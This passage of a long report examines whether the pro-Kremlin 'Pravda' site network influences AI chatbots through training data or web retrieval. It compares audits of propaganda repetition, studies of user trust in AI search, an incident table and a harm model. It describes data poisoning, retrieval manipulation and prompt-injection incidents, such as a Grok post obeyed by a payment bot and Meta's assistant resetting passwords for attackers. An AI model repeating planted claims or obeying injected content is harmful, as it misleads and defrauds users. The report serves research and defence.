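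The Pravda network also has a simpler purpose: to get banned Russian media past EU restrictions. This was probably its original aim, since Shevchenko's 41 new web domains in 2022 date from April to December, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November. The operators may have become interested in AI later. Automatic translation is cheap enough that they could target both human and machine readers.

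### Through training data

Text from the network could reach a chatbot's answer if a developer included it in the model's training data, or if the assistant retrieved it from the web when someone asked a question.

Common Crawl, the archive that researchers searched for hidden instructions, is also a widely used source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains around 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up about one page in 50,000. They could matter more on subjects that few other sites cover.

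DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had memorised propaganda. It gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the web archive Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Being in the archive is therefore not enough for a page to be memorised, probably because developers filter their training data.

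The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not use it to test whether models had memorised them.

There is better evidence that state media in general can influence models during training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined training experiments with audits of commercial products and a cross-country comparison. But a government that controls its country's press can shape much of the text available in that country's language, whereas the Pravda network has far less influence over text in English.

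The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test of 60 models that the Institute of the Estonian Language released in June 2026. The test's 75 questions covered 14 Russian narratives in three languages. The models had no web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), so their answers depended on what they had learned in training. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A low score does not show whether a model learned a false claim from propaganda or from another source.

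### Through live retrieval

The evidence for retrieval is more direct, because many assistants show their sources. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's March 2025 test cited Pravda articles, according to Nukta. NDR found the network among the sources for 2 of 30 queries. Some people also click these links. In the last quarter of 2025, Claude accounted for almost 10% of referrals to the News Pravda site, according to 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. This percentage is weak evidence of how many people were exposed, because a few clicks can make up a large share of referrals to a site with few visitors.

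CheckFirst, a Finnish company, tracks the network's sites with DFRLab. Its investigation *“Pravda” Network* found citations to those sites in Wikipedia. An assistant that used a Wikipedia article with such a citation could repeat a Pravda claim without linking to the network.

### Audits in 2026

The newest audit, from October, found the highest rates of repeated claims. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its questions covered contested or false claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%.

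Many of these answers included a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 28% for Claude. That is about 34% of all Mistral's answers on such claims and 20% of Claude's.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not. Mistral gave eight different answers in eight tries, ranging from no evidence of a takeover to a plain statement that Russia controlled the village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could not find independent confirmation.

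In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a much better result from a mid-July experiment with NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions in English about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put these to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time. A debunk had to challenge the claim at the beginning of the answer, assess it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

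NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search. For this comparison, it counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a search as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. By that measure, chatbots did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

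The British think tank Demos studied a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the foundation's claims, another 31% used the claims without naming their origin, and 52% rejected them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepted that leading questions can get a chatbot to go along with false stories, but argued that this did not prove Russia had rigged websites to influence AI.

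### Audits in 2025

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which started the dispute, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reported that 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules. In a later round, it used neutral questions, leading questions and "malicious" prompts meant to get around safeguards, according to Dataconomy (2025).

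NewsGuard has continued to test chatbots on false claims in the news, not only Russian ones. Chatbots repeated a false claim in 20% of answers in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 35% in August and more than 28% in January 2026. Some rounds used only ten claims, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could change the result considerably.

The August figure had been 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributed both changes to web search. That fits the retrieval explanation, although the models and the claims had also changed.

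*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 English prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, including "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?". Three covered well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

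At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not cite Pravda. Gemini gave about two-thirds of those 21 answers, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Counting links to the network is therefore a poor way to find answers that repeat its claims.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources of any kind. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited such a source, but only two links led to the Pravda network.

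| Audit | Chatbots or models | Topics | What counted against them | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| GDI, 2026 | 2 | Russian claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| NPR, 2026 | 6 | Recent false stories from three countries | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Demos, 2026 | 5 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or strengthening the claim | 16.6% |
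| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | Well-known and obscure Russian claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 4 | Five subjects related to the war | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |

### Why the rates differ

The choice of topic probably explains much of the gap between GDI's audit and the others. GDI deliberately looked for subjects on which a search would find little except Russian claims. In Alyukov's study, all the Pravda citations came from the narrower prompts rather than the three about well-known claims.

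The wording of a question also affected how often chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources. Maristany de las Casas asked about each subject in three ways. For Ukrainian refugees, the neutral question was how European states support them, the biased one suggested that they were taking resources from their hosts, and the most hostile was a request for sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Across all subjects, the share of answers citing such sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for the most hostile. Some of the hostile prompts were explicit requests for supporting material, so a citation in reply does not necessarily mean the chatbot accepted the claim.

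The audits also treat citations differently. ISD counted any answer that linked to a Russian state outlet, even if it did so to debunk the story. Alyukov and colleagues recorded citations separately from support for a false claim. They accused NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown partly contradicts this criticism, because NewsGuard classed some answers as debunks even though they cited the misleading sites. Outsiders can't settle whether the criticism is right without NewsGuard's coding rules.

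Citing an unreliable site can cause problems even when the chatbot doesn't support the site's claim. In Alyukov's study, 30 answers cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, and about a third of them presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

A list of known propaganda sites also misses propaganda published elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives, because such pages also appeared on mainstream sites. ISD found a similar problem when ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

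Language made little difference in ISD's test, but it can matter for some models. The Policy Genome project asked six chatbots about seven Russian narratives in English, Ukrainian and Russian. DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers (two of seven) but in none of its English or Ukrainian answers, according to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven English questions. It once gave a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which looks like censorship by the operator rather than an effect of the Pravda network.

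None of these rates measures how often ordinary users see propaganda. The researchers based their questions on false or contested claims, or on subjects on which Russia campaigns, and most people's questions have nothing to do with these topics.

### Manipulation or missing sources

NewsGuard argues that the manipulation is deliberate because the network is large, appears to have no human readers, and has its claims repeated by chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids are a better explanation. If grooming worked, they would expect chatbots to cite Pravda on many kinds of question, but they found citations only on obscure ones. They also point out that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas they think an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects.

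Neither argument shows what the operators intend. Automated copying covers neglected subjects along with everything else, with very little extra effort. The operators could also be trying hard to influence answers about well-known events and failing because reputable pages rank higher. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the network had little effect on those answers than that nobody was trying to manipulate them.

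The obscure prompts closely followed the wording of Pravda stories, which could also explain the citations. The similar wording would help a search system find those stories even if better pages existed. Researchers could check this by asking about the same obscure events in different words.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Both sides can cite this result, because flooding the web adds questionable sources and a data void is a lack of reliable ones. An experiment could separate the two effects by changing the search results a model receives, as Dong and colleagues did with their unreliable pages. Researchers could vary the number of Pravda articles repeating a false claim and, separately, include or leave out one reliable report. If more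 articles made the model repeat the claim even with the reliable report present, flooding would be effective. If the report prevented the error regardless of the number of articles, the lack of good sources would be the main problem.

Measuring the effect of Pravda articles in training data requires a different test, without web search. If the articles change answers, models trained after 2024 should repeat the network's claims more often than similar models trained without those articles. Developers can make this comparison because they can remove the network's sites from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) already reports excluding them from the training data of a model for European languages.

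GDI ran a small version of the retrieval test on Claude, with and without a list of 191 excluded sites linked to hostile states. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13). The sample was too small to rule out a real effect, but Claude still agreed with some claims when the known sites were blocked.

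## What wrong and manipulated answers do to belief and trust

The Pravda audits measured what chatbots wrote, not what readers believed. A wrong answer can harm people who believe it, such as someone who goes to a swimming pool that is closed. It can also harm people who notice the mistake, because they may later ignore a correct answer, for example about a medicine's side effects.

If a warning makes people doubt every AI answer, they will believe fewer false answers but also reject more true ones. A good warning would lower trust in false answers more than in true ones, so a test of a warning has to include both true and false answers.

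### The same answers presented in six ways

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether the way an AI answer is presented changes how much people trust it. They registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards. Between March 20 and April 2, 2024, they surveyed 4,927 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. The sample roughly matched the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults.

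Each participant read answers to the same nine searches. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four were more ordinary, such as how often adults need vaccines. The researchers took the answers word for word from an early version of Google's AI Overviews.

They randomly divided the participants into six groups of about 800. One group saw plain AI answers. Another saw the same text formatted as a traditional Google result, with a statement that AI had not written it. Each of the other four saw AI answers with a different addition: clickable links to sources, coloured highlighting, the percentage of users who had found the answer helpful, or an introduction to how AI search works.

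Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings to get a trust score. They also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend interested in the subject. The table shows the average differences in points.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
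|---|---:|---:|
| Links, compared with none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One wrong link, compared with all links correct | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Highlighting, compared with none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only doubtful statements highlighted, compared with both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Few users found it helpful, compared with most | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Introduction to AI search, compared with none | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Traditional format, compared with plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |

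These effects are small. Average trust would rise by 0.09 points if one participant in eleven raised their rating by one point and the others kept theirs the same.

Some of Li and Aral's findings are less certain than they first appear. Each person rated nine answers, and the main comparison between groups treated those ratings as independent, which exaggerates its precision. Li and Aral then ran a more suitable check, shuffling the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large. Chance did so about 3% of the time for the effect of links on trust, so that result holds up reasonably well, but 27% of the time for the difference in trust between AI and traditional search. The evidence that people trust AI search less is therefore weak, although participants were less willing to share an answer when they thought AI had written it.

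### Wrong links reassured people too

For seven of the nine searches, the researchers made a second version of the answer with one wrong link. Five of these links were broken, and two led to an irrelevant page. Trust hardly changed, although the margin of error allows for a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the links had added.

Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw. Even there, a wrong link had no detectable effect on trust.

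This part of the experiment tested wrong links but kept the text of the answers the same. However, two of Google's answers contained real errors. One, about fighting inflation, included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Participants who saw this answer with its links trusted it more than those who saw it without them. Li and Aral did not ask whether participants then believed that tax cuts reduce inflation.

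Scammers who plant content benefit from this effect, because an AI search engine that repeats their claims will often link to their pages as the source. The link can make the answer seem better supported to readers who never open it.

### Highlighting doubtful statements

The highlighting had a more useful effect. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers showed both colours and others only orange.

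Li and Aral concluded that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. But they did not test green highlighting on its own, and answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower on trust than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only version accounted for almost all of the overall drop.

The researchers had marked in orange the claims for which they found conflicting evidence online, so some of the extra doubt was justified. But people rated each answer as a whole, so the results do not show whether they also doubted the sound sentences.

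This kind of highlighting could also help an attacker. If someone planted the same false claim on several websites, the system would find similar content elsewhere and might mark the claim green.

### Clicks and time

The paper also reports that people with more trust in AI answers clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on them. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.1 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds, on pages where people typically spent around 50 seconds. Trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure. The researchers could not randomly assign people to trust an answer, so it is unclear whether trust caused these differences.

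The click counts include clicks on the rating questions, so they don't show how many sources people opened. Adding links led people to spend 5.9 seconds longer on each page and click 0.33 more times. Even if every extra click opened a source, that would be only one source for every three answers. Highlighting reduced the time spent on each page by 5.1 seconds, possibly because some people relied on the colours instead of reading closely.

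### When the advice itself is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The fifth conversation tested how much participants relied on the assistant after the first four.

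When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treated the two assistants as equally persuasive. The results suggest that people could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant was misleading them.

The experiments also provide some evidence of the second harm. In the last conversation, the assistant argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong one with others, regardless of how accurate it had been before. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident in their own answer. People who had learned to distrust the unreliable assistant were therefore probably rejecting its good advice along with the bad.

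These were conversations with a chatbot. In AI search, other results on the page might expose a mistake, but whether and when people discover one also varies in everyday searches. A person who gets the wrong opening hours finds out on arrival. Someone who calls a scam phone number may find out only after paying, and someone who reads a false claim about a Ukrainian village may never find out.

People have some ability to recognise bad AI advice, but they still often accept it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and then saw the AI's suggestion. When the two differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

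Explanations can make this worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, defined as

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so if someone accepts 60 answers and 24 are wrong, it is 40%. Explanations led people to accept more answers, and explanations that only supported the answer produced a very high rate of false trust. The rate was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer. AI search often gives only the reasons for its answer, so readers have to look for objections themselves.

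### Warnings and corrections

A general warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned people to see a warning or no warning before they talked to a model that tried to change their views. The warning offered some protection, but participants saw it immediately before the conversation. A search engine would have to show one beside millions of answers, most of them harmless, and people might soon stop reading it.

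Experiments closer to AI search have tested more specific signals. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one in which people chose cars with help from a model that occasionally gave incorrect product information, and another in which a search engine gave wrong medical answers with different expressions of uncertainty. Li and Aral also cite earlier research in which coloured highlighting alerted shoppers to potentially misleading information. Marking specific doubtful statements therefore looks promising, if the system can identify them.

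None of these experiments followed people who had believed a planted AI search answer and later received a correction. They therefore do not show whether a correction would remove the false belief or how many people it would reach.

### What people say about trust

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Among those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in it.

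The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Among those who had encountered AI search answers, 50% said they trusted them. That share is almost identical to Pew's, but many of the other respondents in the Reuters survey were neutral, while nearly everyone else in Pew's expressed distrust. Many people in the Reuters survey also said they checked answers about health or politics against other sources.

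Trust is lower for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that 20% of people across the countries surveyed trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. The figure for news from search engines was 32%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, which quoted the same report. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, or people who distrusted chatbots may have avoided them from the start.

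All these survey questions are about AI answers in general. Someone who reports little trust in AI summaries may still believe a particular phone number when in a hurry, and the surveys would not measure this.

### How often people open the sources

In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. People may overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible.

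Browsing records are better evidence. Pew analysed data from 900 US adults who had agreed to share their online activity. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, according to Library Learning Space (2025). People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, according to TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*.

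That headline presents the summaries as the cause, but Pew did not randomly decide who saw them. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches in each of seven countries in late 2024 and got an AI answer for 49% of questions, but for only 4% of searches for a particular website. A person looking for their bank's website will nearly always click a link, while someone who asks how tall a mountain is may not need to, even without AI. This difference must explain part of the gap. The 8% also counts only clicks on ordinary results, not on the sources cited in the summary.

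The Digital News Report found that 4% of people always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, while GIJN quoted a figure of 42% from the same report. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, but only 9% got news from chatbots in the countries where the institute asked this question. Four out of nine is about 44%, which is consistent with the figure GIJN quoted.

Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. These chatbot users tend to be unusually interested in news, so people who glance at an AI summary while shopping may check much less.

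### Whether incidents destroy trust

None of these surveys compared trust before and after the Grok, Meta or Google incidents to test whether a scandal makes people stop trusting AI, as commentators often assume.

The Reuters Institute came closest to a before-and-after measure of trust, though by accident. Its six-country survey ran from June 5 to July 15, 2025, so some people answered before Grok praised Hitler on July 8 and some afterwards. The published results combine the whole period. A comparison by date would need care because early respondents may differ from late ones. Comparing trust in Grok with trust in other assistants over the same days would help.

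An incident also can only affect people who hear about it. The institute noted that despite all the headlines about Grok, it was still less well known outside the United States than the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, which 20% of people across the six countries recognised.

Jones and colleagues found causal evidence that repeated bad advice can reduce reliance on an assistant when people learn that it was wrong. But their participants had received the bad advice themselves and saw the correct answer within minutes. Reading that a chatbot insulted someone else, or that Meta's assistant gave away a stranger's account, may have much less effect. There is no causal evidence here that any of the real incidents reduced trust, nor is there good evidence that trust stayed the same.

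### Why growing use does not settle the question

Use of AI assistants has continued to grow. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, although Pew changed the question between surveys. The number of people using Grok's AI features also grew by nearly a third in the first quarter of 2026, while regulators were investigating its sexualised images. Some of the new users may have come for the image tools, so the increase is weak evidence that people trusted Grok's answers.

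People can use a product without thinking well of it. In the same Pew survey, adults under 30 were especially likely to use AI, but they were more likely than older people to expect it to harm society and them personally.

Use of AI answers is an even poorer measure of trust when the answers appear by default. A person who distrusts a summary may still read it because it is the first thing on the page. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). A year earlier, only 21% of US adults had told YouGov that such summaries should be the default way to present search results.

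Getting news from a chatbot is more of a choice than getting it from social media, where people often come across news without looking for it. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot use for news was higher in countries where people trusted them more as a news source, and that this relationship was much weaker for social media. Chatbot use may therefore partly reflect trust, although convenience matters too.

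Search companies could measure the effects much more directly by varying how they present answers to randomly chosen users and recording who checks the sources. Li and Aral pointed out that only the companies can run such experiments on their live products, and thought the companies were unlikely to publish the results.

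## How reach changes the harm: the cases compared

The table compares eleven incidents in which someone manipulated or misused an assistant, or changed its instructions. It leaves out attacks known only from researchers' tests. "Unknown" means nobody has published a reliable figure.

| Case | Who controlled the input | What the assistant could do | Who saw or suffered the result | Time until stopped | Measured loss |
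|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's South Africa replies, May 2025 | Someone with access to xAI's system prompt | Reply in public | X users, number unknown | A few hours | Unknown |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI, through restored instructions, and hostile users | Reply in public | X users and people Grok named, number unknown | 16 hours | Unknown |
| Links in adverts on X, 2025 | Scammers | Post a clickable link | 100,000 to over 5 million impressions of the adverts, clicks unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
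| Grok's image edits, 2025–26 | Ordinary X users | Edit photographs and publish them | People in the photographs, number unknown | Two weeks to X's first block on such edits, which was incomplete | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images |
| Grok's crypto wallet, May 2026 | One attacker | Write a post that a payment bot obeyed | One wallet | Unknown | $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned |
| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Attackers | Start a password reset | Owners of Instagram accounts | 44 days | Up to 20,225 accounts, money unknown |
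| Hot-dog champion, 2026 | A journalist | Answer a question | Very few people before the publicity | Unknown | None known |
| Scam phone numbers, 2025–26 | Scammers | Answer a question | Callers, number unknown | Still occurring after seven months | Unknown |
| Alleged NFL impostor, 2026 charges | The accused man, through his own posts | Answer a question | Women who looked him up, number unknown | Unknown | $1.3 million in the whole alleged fraud, AI's share unknown |
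| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | 31 companies | Save a note in a user's memory | People who clicked, number unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pravda network, since 2024 | Operators of pro-Kremlin sites | Answer a question | People asking about obscure claims, number unknown | Not stopped | Unknown |

The best figures come from events that left a record, such as password resets, public posts and a blockchain transfer. Nobody recorded how many people believed a false answer or called a fake phone number, so those losses were not necessarily small.

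### A simple model of harm

For an attack on AI search, the expected harm is roughly

*H* = *N* × *r* × *c* × *a* × *L*.

*N* is the number of searches on the attacker's subject that produce an AI answer. The system retrieves the attacker's content with probability *r*. Retrieved content changes the answer with probability *c*, and a person who sees the changed answer acts on it with probability *a*. *L* is the average loss each time someone acts on a changed answer. For an assistant with permissions, *N* is the number of attempted actions instead.

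Suppose a scammer publishes a fake helpline for a ferry company. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each month, Google shows an AI answer for 60,000 searches for the company's phone number. It retrieves the scammer's page for 10% of them, or 6,000, and gives the fake number in half of those answers. Of the 3,000 people who see it, 2% call and lose $400 each. The expected harm is

60,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 × $400 = $24,000 a month.

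AI Overviews have over 2.5 billion monthly users, and this attack exposes about one in 830,000 of them. If the number of users doubled but the ferry company gained no new customers, the harm would stay the same.

A product's total reach matters more if the scammer can repeat the attack for many companies. At the same rates, fake helplines for 500 such companies would produce 1.5 million false answers and cost people $12 million a month.

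The factors also affect one another. Well-known subjects usually have a high *N* and a low *r*, while data voids usually have the reverse. The most dangerous questions are those that many people ask but few reliable pages answer, such as what phone number to call for a large company that offers support only by chat.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 56% of the websites cited over 40 days appeared only once. A small site therefore has some chance of being cited in Google's answers, but most get very few citations.

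### How often people act on an answer

A fake phone number can harm people who never leave the results page, whereas a phishing site needs a click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found from browsing records that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. At that rate, 3,000 false answers would bring a phishing site about 30 visitors. The study checked only the first three cited links, so the true rate may be a little higher.

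*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that US desktop users visited outside sites with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The rates are not directly comparable, because a session can include several questions and many sessions have nothing to do with web search.

People who click fewer links are less likely to reach a malicious site, but also less likely to see a page that would correct a false answer. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. This experiment is better evidence than Pew's comparison that AI Overviews cause people to click less.

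### How many answers are wrong without an attack

Google's AI answers also contain mistakes that nobody planted. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often they occur. Oumi's software entered questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 4,000 factual questions, into Google. If no AI Overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, sometimes several times. One AI model judged whether the overview answered correctly, and another judged whether the cited sources supported its claims.

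The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reported results for 4,326 searches. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

The Times combined the 9 per cent error rate with Google's total of more than 5 trillion searches a year and reported tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. At 5 trillion searches, that is 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. This would be right only if every search produced an AI Overview, and The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out that many do not. Chandler's *Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, which would fit if overviews appeared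 on half of all searches.

Xu and colleagues measured that share directly by running 55,393 trending US queries through Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, or 16.0% counting repeated queries only once. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word but only 9.5% of the rest.

The browsing study found AI Overviews on about 18% of Google searches. Its click rates match those Pew reported for March 2025, so it probably used the same records and may be out of date. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported higher July estimates of 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, two companies that sell data on web traffic and search.

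The table applies Oumi's 9% error rate to each share.

| Basis for the estimate | Searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 7.0 million |
| Browsing records | 18% | 9.2 million |
| Similarweb | 43% | 22 million |
| Semrush | 48% | 25 million |
| Every search | 100% | 51 million |

Xu's estimate is the best documented, but it may be too low for ordinary searches. Sports accounted for 51% of the trending queries, and sports queries produced an overview less than 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent less topical searches. According to Similarweb, Google also showed overviews more often as the year went on. The Times's "tens of millions" could therefore be roughly right by now, although the calculation behind it was wrong. All the rows apply shares measured partly or entirely in the United States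 to searches worldwide.

### Whether the benchmark resembles real searches

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the Oumi study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on Google's corrected version of SimpleQA. That largely resolves the first objection, but it does not show that the questions are typical of what people search for.

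The test results are probably not typical of everyday use. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explained that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly, so errors should be more common in the test. Oumi's repeated searches may also have captured answers that Google often chooses not to show.

The test could also make Google look better than it is, because Oumi counted an answer as correct if it gave the requested fact, even if the overview got something else wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one case in which Google gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death.

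If the real error rate were only 3%, Xu's share would still imply about 2.3 million wrong answers an hour. However, The Decoder noted that the study did not test whether ordinary search results would have given people better answers.

Xu and colleagues instead tested whether Google's AI overviews matched their sources. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. In 2.7% of cases, a cited page contradicted the claim. The other unsupported claims could still be true but poorly cited. The researchers also could not read sources on social media. If those sources supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

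Oumi found that sources did not support a third of claims. One likely reason this differs from the result Xu's team got is that Oumi checked claims only against the passages Google linked to, while Xu's team used the full pages. The two studies also used different questions.

### Why a few planted answers can matter more than many mistakes

At 7 million wrong answers an hour, Google makes as many ordinary mistakes in two seconds as the hypothetical ferry scam produces in a month. Most of those mistakes probably cost people nothing. For example, one overview in Oumi's test said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. A scammer, however, can choose a subject on which a false answer brings in money. In the ferry example, each false answer costs people an average of $8.

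Some ordinary mistakes are also easier to catch than a claim planted in a data void, where a reader may see nothing to contradict it. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of his death, but an article about the death appeared directly below it.

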